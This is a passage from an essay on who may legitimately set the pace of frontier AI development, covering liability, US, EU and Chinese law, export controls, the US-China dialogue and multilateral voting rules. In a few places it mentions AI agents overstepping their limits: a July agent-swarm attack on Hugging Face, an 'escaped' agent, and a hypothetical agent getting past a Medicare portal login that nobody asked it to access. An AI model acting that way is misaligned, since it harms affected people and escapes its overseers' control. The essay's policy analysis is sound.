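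The number of independent researchers matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would still rather have them than not. John Strand, another security specialist quoted there, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

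Even examiners who can give orders sometimes fail to prevent a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors about its safety and soundness. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had legal powers, but acted too slowly. METR has no such powers, so it would have to rely on somebody else to act on its findings.

### Whether liability can set the price

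Sacks argues that liability already makes misconduct expensive. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it should slow down whenever a delay would prevent more harm than it costs. This approach is appealing because nobody needs a mandate to set the pace for everyone. Courts set the standard and impose the penalties, and each developer decides its own pace. Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

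The usual reply is that the people harmed may not be customers, as in the July attack. That is a stronger objection to relying on the market than to relying on liability, because a pedestrian hit by a delivery van can sue without being a customer. But victims of an AI agent may not know which company's agent harmed them, and many will live in other countries. Grant and Keohane point out that there is no working global system for suing over harm.

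Even a perfect court couldn't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a delay would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point and cost the developer $30 billion. The delay prevents expected harm of

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so it is well worth having. But if the developer is worth $2 trillion and victims would win half the time, it reduces the developer's expected liability by only

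0.01 × 0.5 × $2 trillion = $10 billion.

The developer therefore does better by hurrying. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It means Sacks is more likely to be right about an ordinary hacking incident, which a company can pay for in full, than about the disasters that make people want a slower pace.

Courts could intervene in decisions about pace more directly by forbidding a training run. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. People who fear a future catastrophe would struggle to show a federal court that they face a concrete and imminent injury of their own. The four subscribers in the antitrust case, by contrast, accuse some of the same companies of agreeing to go too slowly.

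The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. An official confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Lina Khan, its former chair, thinks it could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm, according to Karpf. The agency could plausibly act against a developer that misled customers about its safety commitments. But a developer that promised nothing and went as fast as it could would be harder to accuse of deception, so this kind of enforcement may lead companies to promise less.

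### The Australian Medicare portal

Australians use an online portal to deal with Medicare, their public health insurance scheme. If an OpenAI agent interferes with the portal, it puts at risk patients who may never have used ChatGPT and whose government has no part in running OpenAI.

An agent that only opened public pages probably broke no Australian law. If it got past a login, the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data could apply even though the agent was running in the United States, because the offence covers acts abroad that have results in Australia. But prosecutors would have to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is difficult when nobody asked the agent to do it.

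The government also has to find out about the intrusion. The agency that runs the portal might notice it in its own records, but otherwise it depends on OpenAI to tell it. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify people of a serious breach, but doesn't put the same duty on whoever got in. If OpenAI took several weeks to investigate before telling anyone, the patients would be exposed in the meantime, and much of the evidence would be on the company's computers.

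Parliament could require foreign developers to report such incidents promptly and bar those that don't from the Australian market. It could also stop the government from buying OpenAI's products. Either sanction might make the company more careful with Australian systems, but Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so losing that market would hardly change when OpenAI trains its next model. A Senate committee can summon anyone in Australia but can only invite an executive in San Francisco. Parliament can hold Australian ministers much more fully to account for the portal's security and for how quickly they warned patients, although none of them decided to run the agent.

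## What one national government can authorise

The United States Congress could make OpenAI postpone a training run, but Australia's Parliament can't. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, where officials can search an office, freeze a bank account or prosecute a director. A developer can leave a pact with its competitors if it dislikes the terms, but it has to obey a statute or move abroad.

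Voters in a democracy can also remove the people who make the rules. In November 2026, American voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, who thinks voters were showing they are "unhappy about AI". Anthropic's public shareholders can't do anything similar, because the founders outvote them.

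But a general election gives only a loose mandate on AI, because people are also voting on prices, immigration and Trump. The winners may not be able to act on it either. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. When a president elected in 2024 and a Congress elected in 2026 disagree, existing law stays in force, which leaves developers mostly free to choose their own pace.

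### Consent at home and harm abroad

Voters can authorise their government to take risks with their own lives, but not with other people's. If Americans want to accept more danger from AI in return for earlier cures, Congress can accept that danger for them, but it has no authority to accept it for people in Jakarta.

In 1941 an international tribunal applied this idea to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The smelter operated lawfully under Canadian rules, but Canada's permission settled the matter only between the smelter and Canadians. The tribunal, which Canada and the United States had set up together, held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another state, and it ordered limits on the smelter's fumes.

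The Trail tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and it had damaged crops to examine. A government that lets its companies develop AI too fast imposes a risk, and there might be no convincing evidence of injury until a catastrophe happens. The Trail decision therefore gives foreigners good grounds to complain but little remedy.

A patient abroad who waits longer for a drug because Congress slowed American AI developers also has a complaint. But a government needs less authority from foreigners to slow its own companies than to let those companies endanger people abroad, or to stop foreigners from developing AI themselves.

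### Who could block a model in late 2026

Legislators in America, Europe and China mostly wrote their AI rules with finished products in mind, so officials have much more power over a release than over the work that leads up to it:

| | Training | Internal use | Release | Main law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No law written for this; emergency powers disputed | As for training | Voluntary federal review; the Commerce Department can restrict exports | June 2026 executive order; Export Control Reform Act (2018) | None for refusing review; 20 years in prison for deliberate export offences |
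| California | No power to block | No power to block, but large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | No power to block, but developers publish safety plans | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No power to block | No power to block | No power to block, but developers publish safety plans and report incidents | RAISE Act (2025) | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
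| European Union | Most research before a model reaches the market is exempt | Little power if use is purely internal | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | AI Act (2024) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | No general permit in the main published rules | As for training | Many public services need a security assessment and registration first, and officials can suspend them | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

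The European Commission has the strongest published power over releases, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. It could fine a developer with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million. New York's legislature passed a bill forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a milder law.

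The European Commission can do little to slow AI development. If it barred an American model from Europe, the developer could still use that model in San Francisco to help build the next one. Europeans would get the product later but face the risks as soon as everyone else. Europeans faced a similar delay in 2024, when Apple launched its AI features in the United States but kept them off European iPhones for about five months, citing European competition rules.

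The Chinese government may have the most practical power of any government over the pace of its AI developers, and probably has more than its published rules suggest. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Officials who can do that can presumably stop a training run with a phone call. But they may also have the weakest mandate to use this power, because Chinese voters can't remove them in a competitive election and a company that objected would have no independent court to hear it.

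An American president's power to act alone is less clear. AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make American companies pace themselves. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't authorised it. A president who ordered developers to stop training would face the same objection unless a statute allowed it.

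### The White House accord

Trump does not want to give such an order. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An elected president is entitled to reject a slowdown, and his reasons may be good, but in doing so he also decides that people everywhere will keep living with whatever risk the current pace creates.

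His administration has preferred to make arrangements with the companies. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the result. Their complaint is fair, since people can't dispute standards they aren't allowed to read.

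The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September, is public. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system. The companies will also meet to agree on common standards.

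None of these promises limits how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". But nobody can enforce it in court, and the signatories can drop it whenever they choose, whereas a constitution limits people in power whether or not they still like it. The accord also places no duties on companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the meeting.

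Trump's signature means that an elected official publicly approved the companies' promises, which a private pact would lack. But Congress took no part, and a president can't create new legal duties for companies just by signing an accord with them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

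Further federal action may follow. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due in early February, just after the new Congress meets.

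### What Congress might pass

Amodei's November essay contains five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, summarises them in some detail:

- Risk assessment: a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Testing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and other national security risks, and for loss of control. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
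- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access an employee has.
- A speed limit: for 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Pacing: an agency would set capability thresholds and could block companies from training or deploying models beyond them until safety had improved to match.

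A law like this would give officials power over training and internal use, where every government in the table is weakest.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison makes sense because a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If a company needs six months to build each model, a 90-day wait delays it by three months at most, and probably less, since its older models can continue the research. But if its models could build a successor in a week, the company could get through 52 generations in a year without a wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

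Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, still thinks the wait is too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". His objection has some basis, because the wait limits how often models can improve but not how much better each one can be. Amodei leaves the size of each improvement to the capability thresholds, but he doesn't propose any values for them.

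Whoever chose those values would largely set the pace. Congress could give the job to an agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political importance. This requirement would improve the agency's mandate, because elected members would have to vote openly on whether anyone may slow AI development.

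Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project doubt that an agency could do the job at all. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, even an agency with a perfect mandate could make things worse by reassuring people.

Critics also doubt that Anthropic wants the law its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. In October, Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Amodei has written that July's attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so to block a similar swarm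 under the draft, officials would have had to show what a stronger one might do.

The October draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, whereas the proposal in the November essay would let states set stricter rules than the federal government. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and he expects the company to keep opposing strong ones. Amodei may have changed his mind in six weeks, perhaps partly because of the election. Bullock sensibly suggests testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

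Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. A later Congress could repeal the ban, so it would bind future voters less than "permanently" suggests.

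The temporary pause is the more radical part because it changes what happens when politicians can't agree. Under Amodei's plan, developers continue unless an agency stops them, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill keeps them paused until Congress and the president agree on regulations. Congress often fails to agree, so either default could last for years. Supporters of each proposal should be willing to defend the pace that deadlock would produce as well as the one they hope for.

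### Export controls

The American government already slows AI development in other countries, even though its president refuses to slow it at home. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including many that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. It has tightened the rules several times and occasionally relaxed them. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew the caps a few months later.

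The controls target computing power because it is one of the few things China needs that others can withhold. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains that China already has plenty of data, factories and engineers. Chinese executives say the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, who said that the restrictions mean Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang has a reason to complain because he wants the controls lifted, but executives don't usually like to admit publicly that they are at a disadvantage.

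Countries that aren't rivals of the United States can lose access too. Diario TI reports that new American rules on renting chips remotely led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia. A university in Kuala Lumpur could lose the chips for a medical project because officials in Washington fear that a Chinese company will rent similar ones nearby. Experts told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026) that the American government was also deciding access to advanced models "on the fly", which makes it hard for other countries to plan and even harder to object.

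Defenders of American export controls can say that nobody has a right to buy American chips. That argument is good when an American company makes the chip in America, but weaker when the rule binds a factory in Taiwan, whose owners and workers have no vote in American elections. The Dutch government has adopted its own export controls on chipmaking machines. Dutch voters can at least punish the politicians responsible, but the university in Kuala Lumpur has no way to punish the politicians in either country.

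Export controls alone also don't slow frontier AI development, because the leading developers can continue as before. Amodei supports them because a longer lead would give American developers time to slow down without being overtaken. If his estimate of the current lead over China is right, a one-year slowdown could erase it.

The controls would be reasonably justified if the United States planned to use its lead for safety. Under a president who rejects any slowdown, they burden other countries without providing the extra caution that was supposed to justify them.

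### A coalition of democracies

Amodei doesn't want Washington to act entirely alone. His September plan calls for limits among democracies before a global agreement, though he isn't strict about the order. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, the coalition in Amodei's June essay would coordinate on safety standards, chip access, export controls and defence.

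Such a coalition would have the consent of democratic states, as Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires. Voters could remove a member government that joined on bad terms. Free newspapers and independent courts would make it easier to catch a member that broke its promises.

A coalition of democracies would still speak for a minority of the world. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates governments, estimated that 28 per cent of people lived in democracies in 2024. It doesn't class India as a democracy, and including India would raise the figure to about 46 per cent. Whoever decides which countries are democratic enough to join therefore also decides how much of humanity the coalition represents.

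Governments may be tempted to relax the test when a country has something they need. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an American-led agreement on secure supply chains for AI, doesn't deal with the pace of AI development. Its signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and energy for data centres but aren't democracies.

The members also wouldn't be equals, because nearly all the frontier developers in the coalition would be American. A limit agreed by Britain, Japan and Germany would have little effect unless the United States enforced it. If the United States could ignore limits it disliked, its allies would be endorsing American decisions without gaining any control over them. A serious coalition would need a rule that let the other members sometimes outvote the United States, and it is hard to imagine Trump accepting one.

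Chinese officials objected to the plan within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Korea Times reported that the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. China had already taken this position in February 2025. After Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against AI deals with authoritarian regimes, Guo said China opposed "drawing lines along ideological differences", according to PTI's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI*.

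Beijing has an interest in ending chip controls. But Amodei did ask for limits on China's access to chips in the same essay that called for its cooperation, so the Global Times's complaint had a factual basis. It is also odd for an unelected government to complain about being left out of a decision. The 1.4 billion people it governs have a better complaint, because they would live with the coalition's rules and chose neither the coalition nor the government that would respond to it.

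Chinese officials accept that AI is dangerous. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quote the head of the Ministry of State Security, who wanted China to speed up work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". But The Korea Times reports that the dangers that worried him included threats to "ideological security", which in China means the Communist Party's control over political ideas. A limit on AI could therefore make people safer from a rogue swarm but also make it harder for them to criticise their government.

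The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts Amodei's account of the danger but argues that a body with wider legitimacy should hold the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Creating such a body would take time. Meanwhile, the two governments with the most power over frontier AI have started to talk directly to each other.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

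Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on an AI dialogue when Xi visited Washington in late September. American and Chinese negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" but said that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

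Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo called the US-China dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone, but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

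Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced talks about pace, and even their planned incident channel needs work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no general federal law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents, so federal officials might learn of an escaped AI agent from the state of California, the company or Beijing. China may lack people to check what its companies report. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) found that China's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models.

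Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September agreement might already be close to as far as relations between the two countries would allow. But suppose the two governments went further and agreed to stop their developers from training models beyond some level of capability for a year. Would this be any more legitimate than the same agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek?

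A treaty with another government to limit the speed of AI development would clearly be legitimate for Americans. They elect their president and senators, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could also make a looser agreement alone, but the next president could drop it just as easily. The two governments could punish a developer that broke the limit, including one that had never agreed to it. They would also have a strong motive to watch each other, since neither wants to be the only one that slows down.

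Chinese citizens would gain less, because they have no vote on the government that would represent them. People outside the two countries, about 79 per cent of the world's population, would gain even less, because their governments would not take part.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a fairly encouraging precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, then invited other countries to join, and more than a hundred did. People who had no part in the talks were exposed to less radioactive fallout, and the three powers mainly restricted their own activity. China refused to sign and called the treaty an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly. The complaint had some merit, because the three already had large arsenals and could keep testing underground, while China hadn't yet tested its first bomb.

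The same suspicion would apply to an AI deal if the two powers used it to stay ahead. Unlike companies in a pact, Washington and Beijing could also keep outsiders from catching up by refusing to sell them chips. A developer in India or France would then be bound by a limit that its own government had no part in setting, with no obvious way out. The two governments would have a much better case for limiting only their own developers, publishing their inspectors' findings, and letting other countries decide whether to join.

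## Multilateral bodies and how they represent states

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, other countries could join or stay out, but they would have had no vote on the terms. Most countries are used to having no say in such agreements. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body, looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly poorer ones, had joined none.

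The seven countries that joined all seven initiatives were the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. One of the initiatives was a statement by the G7's own ministers, which no other country could have joined, so the choice of initiatives partly determined that figure. It is harder to explain in this way why 118 countries joined none. Some of them may not have been interested, but many were never invited.

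The advisory body didn't represent them either. Its 39 members came from 33 countries but served as individuals, so its Kenyan member couldn't commit Kenya to anything.

### The bodies that exist

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from any country. They review research and aren't supposed to prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

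Losing that vote did the American government little harm because the panel can't make anyone do anything. The dialogue can't force developers to do anything either. Governments, companies and campaigners may attend, and it ends with a summary by its two chairs instead of a vote. In July 2026, at the first session, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these UN initiatives can't lead to binding rules on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

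Governments agreed more easily at India's AI summit in February 2026, where they endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026) counts 86 countries, including the United States and China. A Business Day article from later that year gives 92 "countries and organisations", so both figures may be right. The declaration calls for countries to share AI fairly. It is voluntary, and each government chose whether to endorse it without a vote, which probably explains how American and Chinese officials could both accept it.

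The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, has gone further. According to ENSURED, a research project on global governance, the Council's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) imposes legal duties on any state that ratifies it. The United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate it. But Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it.

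Even if it came into force, the convention would hardly affect the pace of AI development. It lets each government choose how to deal with risks from private companies, and it mostly exempts research on systems that nobody can use yet. That exemption would cover most training. Governments would have to consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but they could decide not to.

### The organisation in Shanghai

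The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed. Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, notes that none of them belongs to the G7 or the EU, and that India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have also stayed out.

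The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. China was the first to approve it, in November (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*), and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November (Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

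Any state may apply to join WAICO, and each member has one vote in its council, so Dominica, with about 70,000 people, counts for as much as China. The members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of the members attend. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 will form a quorum and 18 can make a decision, or fewer if some abstain. Magliveras worries about the early period, when there may be only three members. Two would then form a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

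Chinese scholars quoted in China Daily's *AI can speed up development of Global South* (2026) want developing countries to use WAICO to help write AI rules on an equal footing. Members have equal votes, but Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies and has no obvious reason to be unfriendly to China, points out that this doesn't guarantee them an equal part in preparing decisions. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and will have no permanent, independent body of technical experts. It can accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves. The agreement doesn't limit one donor's share, so an AI developer could pay for much of WAICO's work even though WAICO writes standards for developers.

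WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and none of its listed functions lets it stop a company from training a model. Magliveras thinks it might still adopt binding principles. These would bind its member states, and China is the only member with companies near the frontier.

The founders probably joined for other reasons. The Chinese government has promised 5,000 training places to developing countries and a weather-warning system to 30 countries. In July, Xi also used the Shanghai conference to criticise export restrictions on advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). WAICO is meant to spread AI faster, and its members may be happy with that.

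### Four voting rules and a training limit

Older institutions have voting rules that states could copy if they wanted a body with real power over the pace. Suppose they created one, promised to make their own developers obey it, and then voted on a twelve-month halt to training beyond the present frontier. This table shows who could block the halt under four existing rules if every member voted:

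| | Votes needed to pass | Who could block alone | Who could block together |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), major decisions | 85% of votes, weighted mainly by financial quota | United States | Members with more than 15% of the votes |
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of countries, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest | Nobody | More than a third of all countries, or half of either group |
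| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), board | Simple majority of 35 members | Nobody | 18 members |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against | United States, China, Russia, Britain or France | Any seven members |

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble, and members that put in more money get more votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and China about 6. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but changing members' required contributions, called quotas, takes 85 per cent, so the United States can veto a change alone. China, India, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia together have barely enough votes to block a major decision.

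A body for AI could weight votes by computing capacity. If decisions needed 85 per cent of the vote, the United States, with roughly 74 per cent of the world's capacity, could block any decision but couldn't pass a limit alone. China would have a veto only if it held more than 15 of the remaining 26 percentage points.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, began with a similar idea. To tighten its limits, members needed a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of their total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 they agreed to replace the consumption test with the double majority in the table. A decision to tighten an existing limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. Members have preferred consensus, but they negotiate knowing they could be outvoted.

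Under this rule, neither the United States nor China could block a halt alone, but the United States would need far fewer allies. It belongs to the group of about 50 mostly richer countries, so it would need about 24 others. China counts as a developing country under the protocol and would need about 65. The EU's 27 members make up slightly more than half of the richer group and could block a halt by themselves, although Europe has hardly any frontier developers.

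That result suggests that wealth is the wrong way to divide countries for AI. It would make more sense to put countries with frontier developers in one group and all other countries in the other. But the first group might contain only the United States and China, and each would then have a veto because a majority would require both.

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Its outgoing board picks 13 members of the next one, choosing the countries most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide or in their region. The full membership elects the other 22 so that every region has seats. An AI agency on this model would guarantee seats to the countries that know most about frontier AI while letting the rest outvote them.

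The IAEA's board was designed so that its members could easily be outvoted, partly because its powers are modest. The agency inspects countries that have agreed to inspection, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily. In 2006, the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council over its nuclear programme because it couldn't impose sanctions itself. A similar AI agency might inspect a new laboratory in India thoroughly but inspect OpenAI only when invited.

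The Security Council has the strongest powers of the four. It can order all UN members to act, as it did on terrorist financing in 2001, so it could require every government to halt AI training on its territory. But Trump could veto the order, and so could the Russian government, which has no developer at the frontier. India, which has more people than any other country, has no permanent seat and so no veto. If the Council did order a halt with no end date, any single permanent member could also veto lifting it.

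I think the double majority is the fairest of the four rules, because it requires support from countries in different positions without giving any single country control. It is also the rule the American government would be least likely to accept on an issue it cares about this much.

### Wide membership and power over developers

The bodies that nearly every country can join have very little power over frontier developers. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Chesterman (2026) writes that when UN members discussed AI in 2024, they did not want an ambitious institution and were even less willing to fund one. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body, so he knows how little its members could get governments to accept.

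Maas accepts that most international agreements on AI don't bind anyone. Chesterman says this isn't necessarily bad, because the founders of modern human rights law sought wide participation before deep obligations. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and two binding treaties based on it came into force in 1976. On the same timetable, binding treaties based on a 2026 declaration on the pace of AI would come into force in 2054.

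Chesterman's main complaint is that Maas writes about what "we" should do, using the word more than 400 times in his book to cover states, international bodies and companies with very different powers and motives. A few companies decide what to build and how quickly, so a meeting of every government would still leave out the people who choose when to train models. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) notes that publicly funded universities did much of the early work on machine learning, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford researchers tracked.

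His best example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international human rights law by 2030, but the compact only "calls on" companies to respect human rights.

But governments could have promised to make companies respect those rights. The Montreal Protocol similarly obliges governments to limit production, and they make manufacturers comply. The compact's gentle wording about companies was therefore a political choice, and a treaty on training could be firmer. Chesterman himself cites American chip controls as proof that some states still have power over the industry.

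Each new member of a treaty on training adds something different. Fiji's joining would give Fijians a say but would not slow any developer. If the United States joined, five developers might have to slow down, but American negotiators would want terms that suited them, so giving Fiji an equal vote would make the treaty less attractive to the United States.

The trade-off isn't absolute, because wide membership can also make a limit more effective. Chesterman thinks this is perhaps the strongest argument for including more countries, since companies may move to wherever the rules are loosest. Most of the world lacks the electricity, chips and skilled staff a developer needs, but a rich Gulf state outside the treaty could offer all three, so the other members would benefit considerably if it joined.

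### Governments that don't represent their people

A government's vote in a multilateral body doesn't always represent its people. Cuba, Belarus and Vietnam have signed up to WAICO, and none of them lets voters replace its rulers in a free election. Each of their votes will count as much as that of Brazil, a democracy. An unelected government may also want things from AI that its citizens don't, such as better ways to watch them.

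Rulers and citizens, though, have much the same interest in preventing an uncontrolled swarm of AI agents. A swarm that shut down hospitals in Hanoi would be a disaster for the Vietnamese government as well as for patients. So it is safer to give governments like Vietnam's votes on how fast companies may train models than on what models may say or whom they may monitor. The body's founding treaty would have to limit it to setting that pace and prevent it from taking on other powers later.

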